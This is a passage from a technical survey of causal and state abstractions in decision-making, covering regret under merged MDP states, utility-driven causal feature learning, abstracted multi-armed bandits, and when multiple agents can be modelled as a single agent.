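Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that an agent with a poor abstraction sometimes cannot do better with experience. They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state at random. This setting differs from structural causal models. Here τ merges the agent's observations but leaves its actions unchanged. The agent plays many episodes of H steps each. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the probabilities and acts optimally.

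One example has four states: a start, two rooms A and B, and a goal. From the start, the agent enters either room with equal probability. In room A only the first of two actions can lead to the goal, and in room B only the second can. If the agent doesn't reach the goal, it again lands in A or B with equal probability. Once at the goal, it stays there and earns 1 per step. The abstraction merges the two rooms into one state.

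Suppose an episode has four steps and the right action reaches the goal half the time. An agent that can tell the rooms apart is at the goal with probability 1/2 at the third step and 3/4 at the fourth, so it earns 1.25 on average. An agent that can't tell them apart picks the right action half the time whatever policy it follows, because its past observations are equally likely in both rooms. Each action it takes in a room then reaches the goal with probability 1/4, so it is at the goal with probability 1/4 at the third step and 7/16 at the fourth, and earns 0.6875 on average. That is 0.5625 less per episode, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of episodes, reaching about 560 after a thousand.

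Kandemir and Çelikok relate this loss to a measure of how different the merged states are:

ε = H · η_R + ½H² · η_P,

where η_R is the largest difference in reward between merged states under the same action, and η_P is the largest difference between their distributions over the next coarse state, measured as twice the total variation distance. Here η_R = 0 and η_P = 1, so ε = ½ × 16 × 1 = 8. They prove that in examples of this kind every agent that sees only the merged states loses at least ε/32 per episode, which is 0.25 here. They also show that standard learning algorithms lose at most a constant multiple of ε per episode, plus a cost of exploration that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

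These are worst-case results. If the same action were best in both rooms, merging them need not cause any loss. Even a wrong coarse model can be better for a while, because the agent has fewer states to learn about. The regret of an agent that sees all four states grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so it eventually falls below a regret that grows linearly, though in a large system this may take a long time.

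An agent that chooses its own abstraction may never discover the problem. Kandemir and Çelikok consider agents that score each candidate map by how well it predicts its own coarse labels. A map that merges two states with different best actions can score higher than the correct map, and the data the agent collects while using it never count against it. They show that an agent can avoid this by scoring every map by how well it predicts value, provided that one candidate is correct and rewards depend only on that map's coarse states.

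## Letting the utility function choose the coarse variables, from 2020

So far, the coarse variables have come first and the utility has been stated over them. One can also reverse this order by starting with a utility v over fine states and looking for coarse variables that suit it. An agent does this when it scores maps by how well they predict value, as Kandemir and Çelikok suggest.

### When a fine utility fits the coarse variables

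As the calorie example showed, a fine utility v can be written as a function of the coarse variables exactly when it is constant on every cell of τ. The coarsest map that meets this condition merges all fine states with equal utility under v, and every other map that meets it divides these cells further. For the pumps, v = 10Y − 2(X1 + X2) takes the values −4, −2, 0, 6, 8 and 10, so merging states of equal utility gives the six cells of S and Y again. The cells are the same when pump 2 is broken, although no coarse model over them is then exact.

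Choosing well from a fixed set of actions requires a weaker condition, that there is a coarse utility whose top-ranked actions are all best under v. Suppose both pumps work, but pump 2 is noisy, and running it lowers v by a further 1. Then v is not constant on the cells with S = 1. Running neither pump is worth 1, pump 1 alone 3, pump 2 alone 2 and both 4, so the old coarse utility, 10Y − 2S, still picks the best action, running both. If the noise lowers v by 3 instead, the values are 1, 3, 0 and 2, and running pump 1 alone is best. No utility over S and Y can single out that action, because running either pump alone gives the same distribution over S and Y.

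In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman compare five ways of merging the states of a Markov decision process. Planning in the merged model gives an optimal policy if merged states share a best action and that action has the same value in each. For decisions made in sequence, sharing a best action is not enough. Suppose the best action in each of two rooms is to open a box, which holds a reward of 10 in one room and nothing in the other. An agent that merges the rooms will open the box in either, but it has no reason to choose the room with the reward.

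### Merging by effects

Causal feature learning, introduced in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014), builds coarse variables by merging fine states that have the same effect on a chosen outcome. In the paper's example, the fine states are black-and-white images and the outcome is whether a viewer responds. Adding a horizontal bar to an image raises the chance of a response from 17% to 83%. Adding a vertical bar has no effect, although vertical bars predict a response as well as horizontal ones do, because a hidden factor produces both vertical bars and responses. The method sorts all images into two cells, those with a horizontal bar and those without. Later versions also merge two outcomes if they are as likely as each other under every intervention.

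In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, Kinney and Watson (2020) argue that this merges too little in some decisions and too much in others. They imagine someone deciding whether to smoke and which brand. Each cell below gives the probability of dying at that age, with the utility of that outcome in brackets.

| | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
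| Marlboro | 0.026 (−950) | 0.25 (1,100) | 0.698 (2,100) | 0.026 (2,150) | 1,772 |
| Other brand | 0.024 (−990) | 0.25 (1,050) | 0.702 (2,050) | 0.024 (2,145) | 1,729 |
| Nothing | 0.001 (−1,000) | 0.05 (1,000) | 0.948 (2,000) | 0.001 (2,050) | 1,947 |

The two kinds of smoking have almost the same effects, so "smoker" would be enough to describe both for most purposes. Causal feature learning separates them because the probabilities of their effects differ slightly. But it merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or over, because the two are as likely as each other in every row.

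The second complaint is right about what the merged variable means, but the merger would not affect this decision. The two outcomes are equally likely whatever the person smokes, so giving the merged outcome the average of their utilities leaves all three expected utilities unchanged. The merger would do harm if a new option appeared, such as a treatment that let every non-smoker who would have died before 50 live past 90. The treatment would raise the utility of each of them by 3,050, but the merged variable would have the same value with or without it.

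### Kinney and Watson's pragmatic version

Kinney and Watson propose to merge by utility instead. Two outcomes are equivalent if they have the same utility for every value of the cause. This is the requirement that v be constant on cells, applied to outcomes. Two values of the cause are equivalent if both maximise expected utility or if neither does:

c ~ c′ if EU(do(c)) and EU(do(c′)) both equal the maximum, or both fall short of it.

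Every cause therefore becomes a variable with at most two values, "best" and "not best". In the smoking example, "best" means not smoking and "not best" means smoking, as Kinney and Watson wanted, and the four age groups stay separate.

The relation merges the brands because both are worse than not smoking. The similarity of their effects, which made the relation attractive, plays no part. A third way of smoking with an expected utility of 0 would be merged with them too. Someone who cannot quit would want to know that Marlboro's expected utility is 43 higher than the other brand's, but the merged variable omits this. With the broken pump, the relation separates "pump 1 alone" from all other actions. If pump 1 then fails too, the merged variable cannot rank the remaining actions.

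Kinney and Watson wanted to keep a theorem by Chalupka and colleagues that made causal feature learning practical. Observational data alone is enough to group images by how well they predict the response. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, for almost all models that produce a given grouping of this kind, images in the same group also have the same causal effect, so each group needs only one experiment. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of models.

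The pragmatic counterpart groups values of the cause by their expected utility, as calculated from observational data. Kinney and Watson prove that, in almost all models, no group contains both a best intervention and an inferior one. They concede that such results matter only to someone who accepts this way of measuring the space of models. Their theorem also ranges over all models, whereas Chalupka and colleagues first fix the observational grouping. Among all models, exact ties in expected utility are rare unless the utilities force them. In almost every case, then, each group has one member, and the theorem, though true, does not reduce the number of experiments needed. In practice the algorithm clusters values whose expected utilities are nearly equal, which the theorem does not cover.

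### Two experiments

The first experiment uses a simulated cause C and effect E, each with values −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a hidden variable that influences both. Kinney and Watson drew 10,000 samples and gave them to both methods.

| Method | Values of C it merged | Values of E it merged |
|---|---|---|
| Causal feature learning | −1 and 1 | −2 and 2 |
| Pragmatic version | −2 and 2 | −1 and 1 |

Utility here depends on C as well as E. In the observational data, the expected utility is 2.25 when C is −2 or 2, 4.50 when C is −1, and 7.50 when C is 1. Someone using the first method's variables could not distinguish C = −1 from C = 1.

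Both algorithms carry out only the observational stage, which is risky here because of the hidden variable. The simulation's equations imply that setting C to −1 would produce E = 1 about 32% of the time, compared with 19% for setting C to 1. So causal feature learning merged two causes with different effects, and the example is one of the exceptional cases its theorem excludes. The expected utilities barely change under intervention, so C = 1 is still the best choice and the pragmatic grouping still holds.

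The second experiment returns to the El Niño data, 13,140 pairs of maps of wind and sea surface temperature on a 9 × 55 grid. Kinney and Watson chose a utility that is about 3 at 26°C and about −1 at temperatures 0.3 degrees or more away. (The printed formula is missing a minus sign. As printed, it would make utility grow without limit away from 26°C.) Causal feature learning finds four wind patterns, including those that bring El Niño and La Niña. The pragmatic version, also set to find four, picks out only one distinctive pattern, an extreme form of the westerly wind behind El Niño. Kinney and Watson read this as the view of an agent that dreads El Niño and cares little about other weather.

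### What the fit costs

A person who loses money in La Niña years would find those variables useless. This is a general drawback of fitting variables to one utility. A map that serves two people may merge states only if each person values those states equally. The pump owner's utility needs six cells, while a neighbour who minds only whether pump 2 is running needs two. A map that suits both has to record the number of pumps running, the state of pump 2 and whether the job succeeded, which separates all eight fine states again.

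Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measure how fast the room for simplifying a model shrinks as it must be right for more policies and value functions. They call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if both give the same immediate reward plus discounted value of the next state. With ten states and two actions, and rewards already known, a transition model has 180 free numbers. Requiring it to be right for two independent policies and three independent value functions leaves at most 140 free. With ten value functions, none are left and only the true model qualifies. An agent can use a simplified model to reserve its limited capacity for what matters to its purpose, but this works only while that purpose stays fixed.

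Kinney and Watson consider the objection that their method trivialises the problem, because it hands back some agent's interests and discovers nothing about the system. They reply that discovery is always directed at a goal, including the discovery of which large-scale states are worth naming. That is a fair defence of the method as an account of science, but the method doesn't help with carrying a utility to a finer model. Its algorithm takes as input the utility of every cause and effect in the data, which the pullback was supposed to supply. Merging outcomes of equal utility and then pulling the result back just gives the original v again. The method can still identify distinctions that someone with a known v may safely ignore.

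Some later methods do not need a complete utility function. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) compresses a set of variables while keeping as much causal control as possible over one chosen target. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also starts from a target Y, a single number computed from the fine state, and learns one coarse cause Z for it. It picks the map that minimises the average gap between the two routes to a coarse distribution. It rules out direct interventions on Y, so any change in Y must come through Z. If Y is a crop's yield, everyone whose utility depends only on the yield can share the same Z, whether they want more of it or less. The theory in *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024) predicts that agents prefer the most compressed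 model, other things being equal, but accept more detail when the information is worth more to their decisions.

### Property-driven abstraction

In July 2026, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues applied the idea to sequences of decisions in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*. A property here is a set of target states and the aim of maximising or minimising the chance of reaching them. It amounts to a utility of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, or the reverse. Their running example is an electric taxi on a 3 × 3 grid, with 93 states that record its position, battery level and whether it has a passenger. Trying to move uses battery, even when the taxi gets stuck in traffic, which happens 10% of the time. The property is to minimise the chance of an empty battery.

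The method first solves the full model, which gives each state a value, the best achievable probability. It then uses a threshold to collect states, such as those with good values, and searches for the smallest sets of conditions that guarantee membership in the collection. One such set is "battery at least 1, x at least 2 and y at least 2", which places the taxi at the charging station. States that satisfy the same sets of conditions form a cell. The abstraction drops the passenger, who makes no difference to the battery, so it would be no use for planning deliveries.

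Schmidt and colleagues try two other ways of forming cells. An iterative version repeats the search on successive slices of the state space and produces finer cells. A cruder version only drops variables that appear in none of the conditions.

The states in a cell can still behave differently, so the problem of the broken pump returns. Schmidt and colleagues compare equal weights, intervals of transition probabilities, and a game in which an opponent picks the fine state. They prove that the intervals and the game always give a range containing the true value. Equal weights can give a value that is too low or too high. In one small model where the true value is 0.6, they give 0.5 under one grouping and 1 under another.

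The experiments used standard test models of grid worlds, network protocols and schedulers. The basic method kept less than 20% of the states in 13 of 14 cases. The iterative version usually kept more, but it gave the tightest ranges and the best policies. Its ranges were narrow in 10 of the 14 cases, though its policies were good in only 5. Dropping whole variables did worst, and in 38% of the models it dropped none.

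The choice of aggregation mattered too. The intervals ran from 0 to 1 in about half the models, which is no help to a decision-maker, while the game often determined the value exactly. Equal weights gave reasonable policies in about 35 of 44 experiments and near-perfect ones in almost half, but there was no warning when they failed. The abstractions worked best where whole variables, or large parts of their ranges, were irrelevant to the property.

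Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that having to solve the full model first is a serious limitation, since the solution already gives the best policy. Finding the conditions was also slow, and some searches had not finished after 12 hours. The method can be useful only if the conditions carry over to models too large to solve. When they applied conditions from small models to larger versions of the same problem, the abstractions again kept less than 20% of the states. The resulting policies were close to optimal on several large models but as bad as the worst possible policy on others. Walsh and colleagues had proposed a more cautious form of reuse, which solves several sample tasks and keeps every variable that matters in any of them. This can also fail if there are few sample tasks or the new task is unusual.

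## Choosing actions across two levels, 2024 to 2026

Schmidt and colleagues had to solve the full model before they could build a coarse one. Other researchers have recently started with both models and studied what a solution to one implies about the other. The two models may have separate rewards or describe different agents, so the fine utility need not be the pullback of the coarse one.

### Two bandits and two errors

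Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, study bandit problems, where an agent learns by trial and error which action brings the highest average reward. In a causal bandit, the actions are interventions on a causal model and the reward is one of the model's variables.

An abstraction links a fine bandit to a coarse one. Every fine action has a coarse counterpart, every coarse action has at least one fine implementation, and a map sends each fine reward to a coarse reward. Two departments of an online company might have such a pair of models if both studied the same advertising campaign but recorded different details. If one department has found its best action, the other might want to use that result.

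Each bandit has its own numerical rewards. One department might measure profit in pounds, while the other records only whether profit met a target. Zennaro and colleagues therefore define two errors. Let Y be the fine reward, τ(Y) the coarse reward it maps to, and Y′ the reward in the coarse model. Then

e = the largest distance, over all fine actions a, between τ(Y) after a and Y′ after ω(a),

s = the largest distance, over all fine actions a, between Y after a and τ(Y) after a.

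The interventional consistency error, e, is an abstraction error for the reward variable. The reward discrepancy, s, measures how much the map changes the rewards. Both use the Wasserstein 2-distance, the square root of the average squared distance that probability has to move. Zennaro and colleagues chose it because the averages of two distributions can't differ by more than this distance.

The pump example illustrates both errors when its utility is used as the reward. If pump 2 is broken, the coarse model gives the wrong chance of success for do(S=1). Correcting it requires moving 0.4 of the probability a distance of 10, so e = √(0.4 × 10²) ≈ 6.3, while s = 0. Suppose instead that both pumps work but pump 2 is noisy, and that the fine reward falls by a further 3 whenever it runs, while the coarse reward ignores the noise. Then e = 0 and s = 3.

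Going from the fine reward to its coarse image changes an action's average by at most s, and going from there to the coarse model's prediction changes it by at most e. So

|expected reward of a − expected reward of ω(a)| ≤ e + s.

For the noisy pump, the difference is exactly 3. For the broken pump, it is 4, well below the limit of 6.3. The Wasserstein 1-distance, which averages distances without squaring them, also limits the difference between averages, and its limit for the broken pump would be exactly 4.

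### An exact map that loses the best action

If e = 0, the abstraction is exact for rewards. Zennaro and colleagues prove that even then, the best fine action need not map to the best coarse action. They give two counterexamples, one that swaps the labels of the actions and the outcomes and another that keeps the rewards in order.

In that example, there are two actions, T = 0 and T = 1, which carry over unchanged. The fine reward is 1, 1.1 or 1.2. The map sends 1 and 1.1 to a coarse reward of 0, and 1.2 to a coarse reward of 1. (The paper's appendix misprints the labels of the coarse actions, but the probabilities show which is which.)

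| Action | P(Y=1) | P(Y=1.1) | P(Y=1.2) | Expected fine reward | Expected coarse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T=0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1.115 | 0.40 |
| T=1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.100 | 0.45 |

The coarse model gives exactly the right probabilities for its own rewards, but T = 0 is the better action in the fine model and T = 1 is the better action in the coarse one. A decision-maker using the coarse model who copies the fine model's best action loses 0.05 every time.

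This is consistent with the earlier result that exact abstractions preserve expected utility, which applies only when the fine utility is the pullback of the coarse one. Here the pullback would assign a utility of 0 to fine rewards of 1 and 1.1, and a utility of 1 to a fine reward of 1.2. The two actions would then have expected utilities of 0.40 and 0.45 in both models, and T = 1 would be the better action in both. The reversal can occur only if the fine utility distinguishes between rewards of 1 and 1.1.

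Choosing different coarse rewards would not help. T = 1 is more likely to give the better coarse reward, so it has the higher expected coarse reward for any two values that rank the better one higher. The problem arises because the action changes the mixture inside a cell. When the coarse reward is 0, the fine reward averages about 1.06 after T = 0 and 1.02 after T = 1. Jones's ticket had the same effect on the value of a convertible.

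### When the best action carries over

Zennaro and colleagues also give a condition that prevents such reversals. Let the gap be the difference in expected fine reward between the best action and the next best. The best fine action maps to a best coarse action if

e + s ≤ ½ × gap.

The earlier rule for a safe coarse choice also applies in the other direction. A fine action that leads by more than 2(e + s) still leads in the coarse model. If it leads by exactly 2(e + s), another action can tie with it in the coarse model.

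In the example, the gap is 0.015, so e + s would have to be at most 0.0075. But s is about 0.83, mainly because the coarse rewards of 0 and 1 are far from the fine ones. Coarse rewards of 1.05 and 1.2 would reduce s to about 0.04, which is still about five times the limit.

The condition also prevents the best action from sharing a coarse counterpart with any worse action. Two implementations of the same coarse action each have a value within e + s of its coarse value, so their values differ by at most 2(e + s), which is less than the gap when e + s is less than half the gap. The restriction is demanding because merging nearly equally good actions is one of the main reasons for using a coarse model.

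A map can also fail the condition and still preserve the best action. Suppose utilities in the coarse pump model are half their original values. The three coarse actions are then worth 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 instead of 1, 3 and 5, and running both pumps is still best. The condition fails because s is about 2.9 and half the gap is 1. The errors depend on the units of the two rewards, although changing the units of a utility function does not affect choices.

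One can avoid the problem of units by comparing rankings directly. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a fast neural network that stands in for a climate simulator called CICERO-SCM. Agents choose emissions, and their rewards depend on temperature. A network that is accurate on test data may still lead agents to different policies, since small errors can build up over a long period. The researchers therefore replayed 1,000 emission paths from training in both models. They compared the temperatures, and also the rankings of the paths by reward, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs that both models rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. (It has no connection with the abstraction map τ.)

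The network largely preserved the simulator's ranking, though according to the paper, replay does not formally guarantee this. Policies not visited in training might still be ranked in a different order. In the example with rewards of 1, 1.1 and 1.2, Kendall's τ would be −1, the worst possible score, because the only pair of actions is reversed.

### Copying actions and estimates

Zennaro and colleagues simulated three ways of using a fine solution in a coarse bandit. The simplest is to copy the best fine action. When the map preserved the best action, the expected loss per choice fell to zero as the fine agent learned. When the map swapped the labels, the loss did not fall to zero however well the fine agent learned, because the two actions were worth 0.62 and 0.38 and copying the wrong one loses 0.24 per choice.

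The coarse agent can instead copy every action that the fine agent tries while learning, and estimate its own expected rewards from the coarse rewards it receives. One experiment compared two maps between the same pair of models. In the fine model, three doses of a treatment had expected rewards of 0.62, 0.38 and 0.42, and doing nothing had an expected reward of 0.56. In the coarse model, two doses had expected rewards of 0.45 and 0.55, and doing nothing had an expected reward of 0.47.

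| | Fine doses that map to the coarse dose worth 0.45 | Fine doses that map to the coarse dose worth 0.55 | Largest error in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.62 | 0.38 and 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Map B | 0.38 | 0.62 and 0.42 | 0.13 |

Although the two maps are almost equally inaccurate, copying did better than learning from scratch under map B and worse under map A. As the fine agent learns, it increasingly chooses the dose worth 0.62, which map B converts to the best coarse action and map A converts to the worst. The size of the abstraction error is therefore a poor predictor of whether copying will work, unless the error is small enough to meet the half-gap condition.

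A third possibility is to transfer the fine agent's estimates of expected rewards, converting them with a straight line fitted to the reward map. The coarse agent starts from the converted estimates and discards actions that they rule out. This did better than learning from scratch when both models had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but worse when the coarse rewards were 0.4, 0.5 and 10. When the coarse rewards are spaced so unevenly, an average fine reward doesn't determine an average coarse reward. For example, a certain reward of 1 and a coin toss between 0 and 2 have the same average in the fine model, but their coarse counterparts average 0.5 and 5.2.

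Zennaro and colleagues also tested the methods on a model of an email campaign based on data from the software company Adobe. The coarse version left out the sending time, merged two of the three products and reduced four purposes to two. Over 1,000 rounds, all three methods had less regret than learning from scratch. The case was favourable because the map preserved the best action and merged the two best actions in the fine model. The transferred estimates were too imprecise to rule out any coarse action, so they helped only as a starting point.

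### Searching the coarse model first

People more often have a cheap coarse model and want to act well in an expensive fine one. In *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues study this case. They do not assume that the best coarse action contains the best fine one. They prove only that the coarse counterpart of the best fine action has an expected reward in the interval

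from (best coarse reward) − 2(e + s) to (best coarse reward).

Any implementation of the best coarse action has a fine value of at least the best coarse reward minus (e + s). The best fine action is worth at least as much, and moving to its coarse counterpart loses at most another e + s. The counterpart's reward is therefore at most 2(e + s) below the best coarse reward, so someone searching for the best fine action can ignore every coarse action whose reward is lower than that.

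Their algorithm, AT-UCB, has three steps:

1. Try each coarse action the same number of times and average its rewards.
2. Discard the coarse actions whose averages are more than a threshold below the highest average. The theory sets this threshold at 2(e + s).
3. Run a standard bandit algorithm, UCB, on the fine actions that implement the remaining coarse ones. UCB adds an allowance for uncertainty to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest total.

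With the original pumps, e and s are both zero, so only do(S=2) remains and the search ends. With the broken pump, the threshold is 2 × 6.3 = 12.6, but the coarse values range only from 1 to 5, so the algorithm discards nothing and can still find that pump 1 alone is best.

The Wasserstein 2-distance can make the threshold larger than necessary. When the two ways of running one pump were worth 2.8 and 3.2, the coarse value of 3 was wrong by 0.2. But an error of 0.02 in the chance of success, over a distance of 10, gives e ≈ 1.4 and a threshold of about 2.8, so the algorithm would keep do(S=1), which is 2 behind. The proof needs only a limit on the errors in expected reward. If these were known to be at most 0.2, a threshold of 0.4 would be enough, and the algorithm could discard do(S=1).

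The benefit comes from having fewer fine actions to learn about. In the paper's limit on total regret, each remaining inferior action contributes 3Δ + 16 ln(n)/Δ, where n is the number of fine rounds and Δ is how far the action falls short of the best. If n is one million and Δ = 0.5, that is about 444, so discarding 90 such actions would lower the limit by about 40,000. However, each coarse trial adds a fixed amount to the limit, and the chance of discarding the wrong actions adds a small further term.

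Dyer and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated epidemic in ten communities of 100 people each. Some communities catch and spread the virus more easily than others, and people who recover eventually become susceptible again. The learner chooses one community to lock down for a fixed period, and the reward is minus the total number of infections over time. The coarse model has four communities of 50 people and uses time steps four times as long.

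The learner had 100 rounds in the fine model, and in each round it chose a community and ran a whole simulated epidemic. AT-UCB could first use 20 rounds in the coarse model, five for each coarse community. Averaged over 10 repeats, AT-UCB had less regret than UCB alone when the threshold was small. The advantage shrank as the threshold rose, because it kept more of the inferior communities.

This case was easy because the best fine community belonged to the best coarse one and the coarse rewards varied little from run to run, so even a small threshold rarely discarded the right answer. The experiment also used a range of thresholds instead of 2(e + s), which might have been useless here because the two rewards are on different scales. The fine reward adds up infections among 1,000 people at 101 points in time, and the coarse reward does so among 200 people at 26 points. If a tenth of the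 population is infected on average, the totals are about 10,100 and 520, so e + s would be at least 9,580. The coarse rewards can't differ by more than 5,200, so the algorithm would discard nothing unless someone rescaled the rewards first.

Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that e + s may be unknown. An expert might supply an upper limit, but estimating it takes a lot of experimentation because it depends on the worst case over all actions. The guarantee also requires enough coarse trials to tell which actions fall below the threshold, and that number depends on differences in reward that are not yet known. With four coarse actions and 100 fine rounds, the formula requires about 96/g² coarse trials, where g is the margin by which the relevant actions clear the threshold, measured in units of the random variation in rewards. Twenty trials are enough only if g is at least 2.2. The algorithm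 also doesn't use the causal structure of either model, which other bandit algorithms use to learn faster.

### Several agents as one

A bandit problem has one decision-maker, but Jørgensen and colleagues consider fine models with several agents, each with its own utility function. They ask when a coarse model can treat these agents as a single agent. People treat a country this way when they say it wants something, although its citizens want different things.

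The test extends exact abstraction. The coarse model must match the fine one both when nobody intervenes and when somebody changes the rules that determine the variables, such as how rewards depend on an agent's surroundings. The single coarse agent must also choose what maximises its expected utility in every such situation. The test concerns behaviour, so the group does not need shared intentions or a leader.

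The main example is an actor–critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses an action, which affects the state of the world and so the reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, not the reward itself, and the critic's utility is minus the squared error of that prediction.

In the simplest version, there are two actions and two states. Suppose action 0 leads to the good state 20% of the time and action 1 does so 70% of the time. A reward of 1 arrives 90% of the time in the good state and 10% of the time in the bad one. The critic's most accurate predictions are

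action 0: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26,

action 1: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

The actor picks action 1. Swapping the reward rates of the two states changes the critic's predictions to 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. An agent that maximised expected reward would choose the same actions in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for all transition and reward probabilities. The coarse model leaves out the critic and contains one agent whose utility is the reward.

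This solves a puzzle from earlier work by Kenton and colleagues. A standard test for incentives, applied to the actor and critic separately, suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state, yet the whole system behaves as if it has one. In the coarse model, the single agent has an incentive to influence the state because the state affects its reward.

The result covers interventions on the actor, the state and the reward, but not on the critic, which has no counterpart in the coarse model. If someone fixed the critic's predictions at 0.8 for action 0 and 0.1 for action 1, the actor would always choose action 0, whatever the true rewards, so the system would no longer behave like a reward maximiser.

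Pulling the reward back to the fine model gives every state there a definite utility, but this utility belongs to neither part. When the actor has chosen action 1, the three utilities are as follows.

| | Pulled-back utility | Actor's utility | Critic's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward arrives | 1 | 0.66 | −0.12 |
| No reward | 0 | 0.66 | −0.44 |
| Expected value | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.22 |

The actor's expected utility equals the expected reward only because the critic's prediction is accurate. Once the action is fixed, the actor's utility doesn't depend on whether the reward arrives.

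Two agents that share a utility function may not act as a single agent would. In another example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a utility of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents can also settle on 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The coarse model has one solution and the fine model has two, so the abstraction fails. It succeeds if each agent expects the other to adapt to its choice, since both then choose 1.

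Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule out a group agent. If the rules the parts follow never respond to changes in the rest of the system, the whole can't be an agent in any interesting sense, provided that τ does not merge different settings of the variables the whole reacts to. This condition is needed because merging settings can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose a valve opens above 30 degrees, and the coarse model records only whether the temperature is above 20. When the coarse model records "warm", the valve is usually open in a hot climate and usually closed in a mild one, so it seems to adapt to the climate.

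### Countries as voters' agents

The same paper's simulation of pollution votes has five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from the world total. If q is the country's pollution and Q is the world's, the citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

with different values of a, b and d for different people. Taxes or advocacy can reduce a, the benefit from pollution.

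Each country sets its pollution level by one of three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Payments between citizens make it in everyone's interest to report truthfully. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides the level.

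The coarse model has five agents, one per country, with utilities of the same form as a citizen's. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' utilities. They tested its predictions of pollution on 500 new interventions. The baseline always predicts the pollution that occurs without any intervention. The errors are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

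| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

If every citizen had preferences in the middle of the simulated range, the world total would be about 8.3 under VCG voting, so the errors for VCG and median voting are small by comparison. Treating countries as agents did worse than the baseline under the random dictator rule, even though the researchers supplied one of the model's parameters to help it.

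An exact abstraction is known to exist only for VCG voting, where the country maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, and that sum has the same form as each citizen's utility. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from learning the intervention map. No exact country utility is known for median voting, so its low error shows only that a utility of this form fits well over the range of interventions tested.

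The voting rule determines whose preferences a country's utility reflects. Suppose a country has three people who ignore the rest of the world, and their utilities from a pollution level q are 0.4q − q², 0.4q − q² and 0.7q − q². They prefer pollution levels of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.35, respectively. If a tax then lowers the third person's coefficient on q from 0.7 to 0.4, all three prefer 0.2.

| Voting rule | Pollution before the tax | Pollution after the tax |
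|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Random dictator | 0.2 or 0.35 | 0.2 |

Under VCG voting, the country acts on the sum of the three utilities, 1.5q − 3q². Pulling this sum back to the citizens' model gives a well-defined function of their situation, but the function is highest at q = 0.25, which is no citizen's preferred level. An adviser who used it to help one citizen would therefore give the wrong advice. Under median voting, the country behaves like either of the first two citizens. The third citizen's preferences don't affect the country's utility, so the tax has no effect on pollution.

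Under the random dictator rule, the country's utility depends on who decides each time. A coarse model that drew each country's utility at random from its citizens' utilities would reproduce the probabilities of the outcomes. But the country would then have no single utility to pull back.

Even when treating a country as an agent works well, its behaviour doesn't fully determine its utility. The predicted pollution depends only on the ratios between the three coefficients in a country's utility, so doubling all of them doesn't change the prediction. The sum of the citizens' utilities and their average therefore predict the same pollution. Anyone adding the utilities of two countries would still have to choose between the sum and the average, because the sum gives a country of 400 people more weight than a country of 100, while the average gives both the same weight.

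## Rival maps that pass the same test

More than one exact map can connect the same two causal models, just as more than one utility function can fit a country's behaviour. Pulling a utility back through any one of these maps gives every allowed action the same expected utility in both models. But the same utility can rank actions in opposite orders when it is pulled back through different maps.

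### A coin and its copy

Let A be a fair coin, equal to 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let B copy A with an error rate of 0.1. B equals 1 with probability 0.9 when A is set to 1, and with probability 0.1 when A is set to 0. The coarse model has two variables, A′ and B′, that behave exactly as A and B do. The coarse utility is u = B′.

One exact map keeps the labels as they are. Another swaps the labels 0 and 1 on both variables, so that τ(a, b) = (1 − a, 1 − b) and ω sends do(A=1) to do(A′=0). If A is set to 1 in the fine model, B is 1 with probability 0.9, which τ turns into B′ = 0. In the coarse model, do(A′=0) also makes B′ equal 0 with probability 0.9, as exactness requires.

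If the map keeps the labels, u pulls back to B and do(A=1) is worth 0.9. If the map swaps them, u pulls back to 1 − B and the same action is worth 0.1.

Stricter definitions don't rule out the swap. It still passes if one also allows interventions on B, or leaves the coin alone. Each coarse variable summarises one fine variable, so the swap gives a constructive abstraction, the strictest kind that Beckers and Halpern define.

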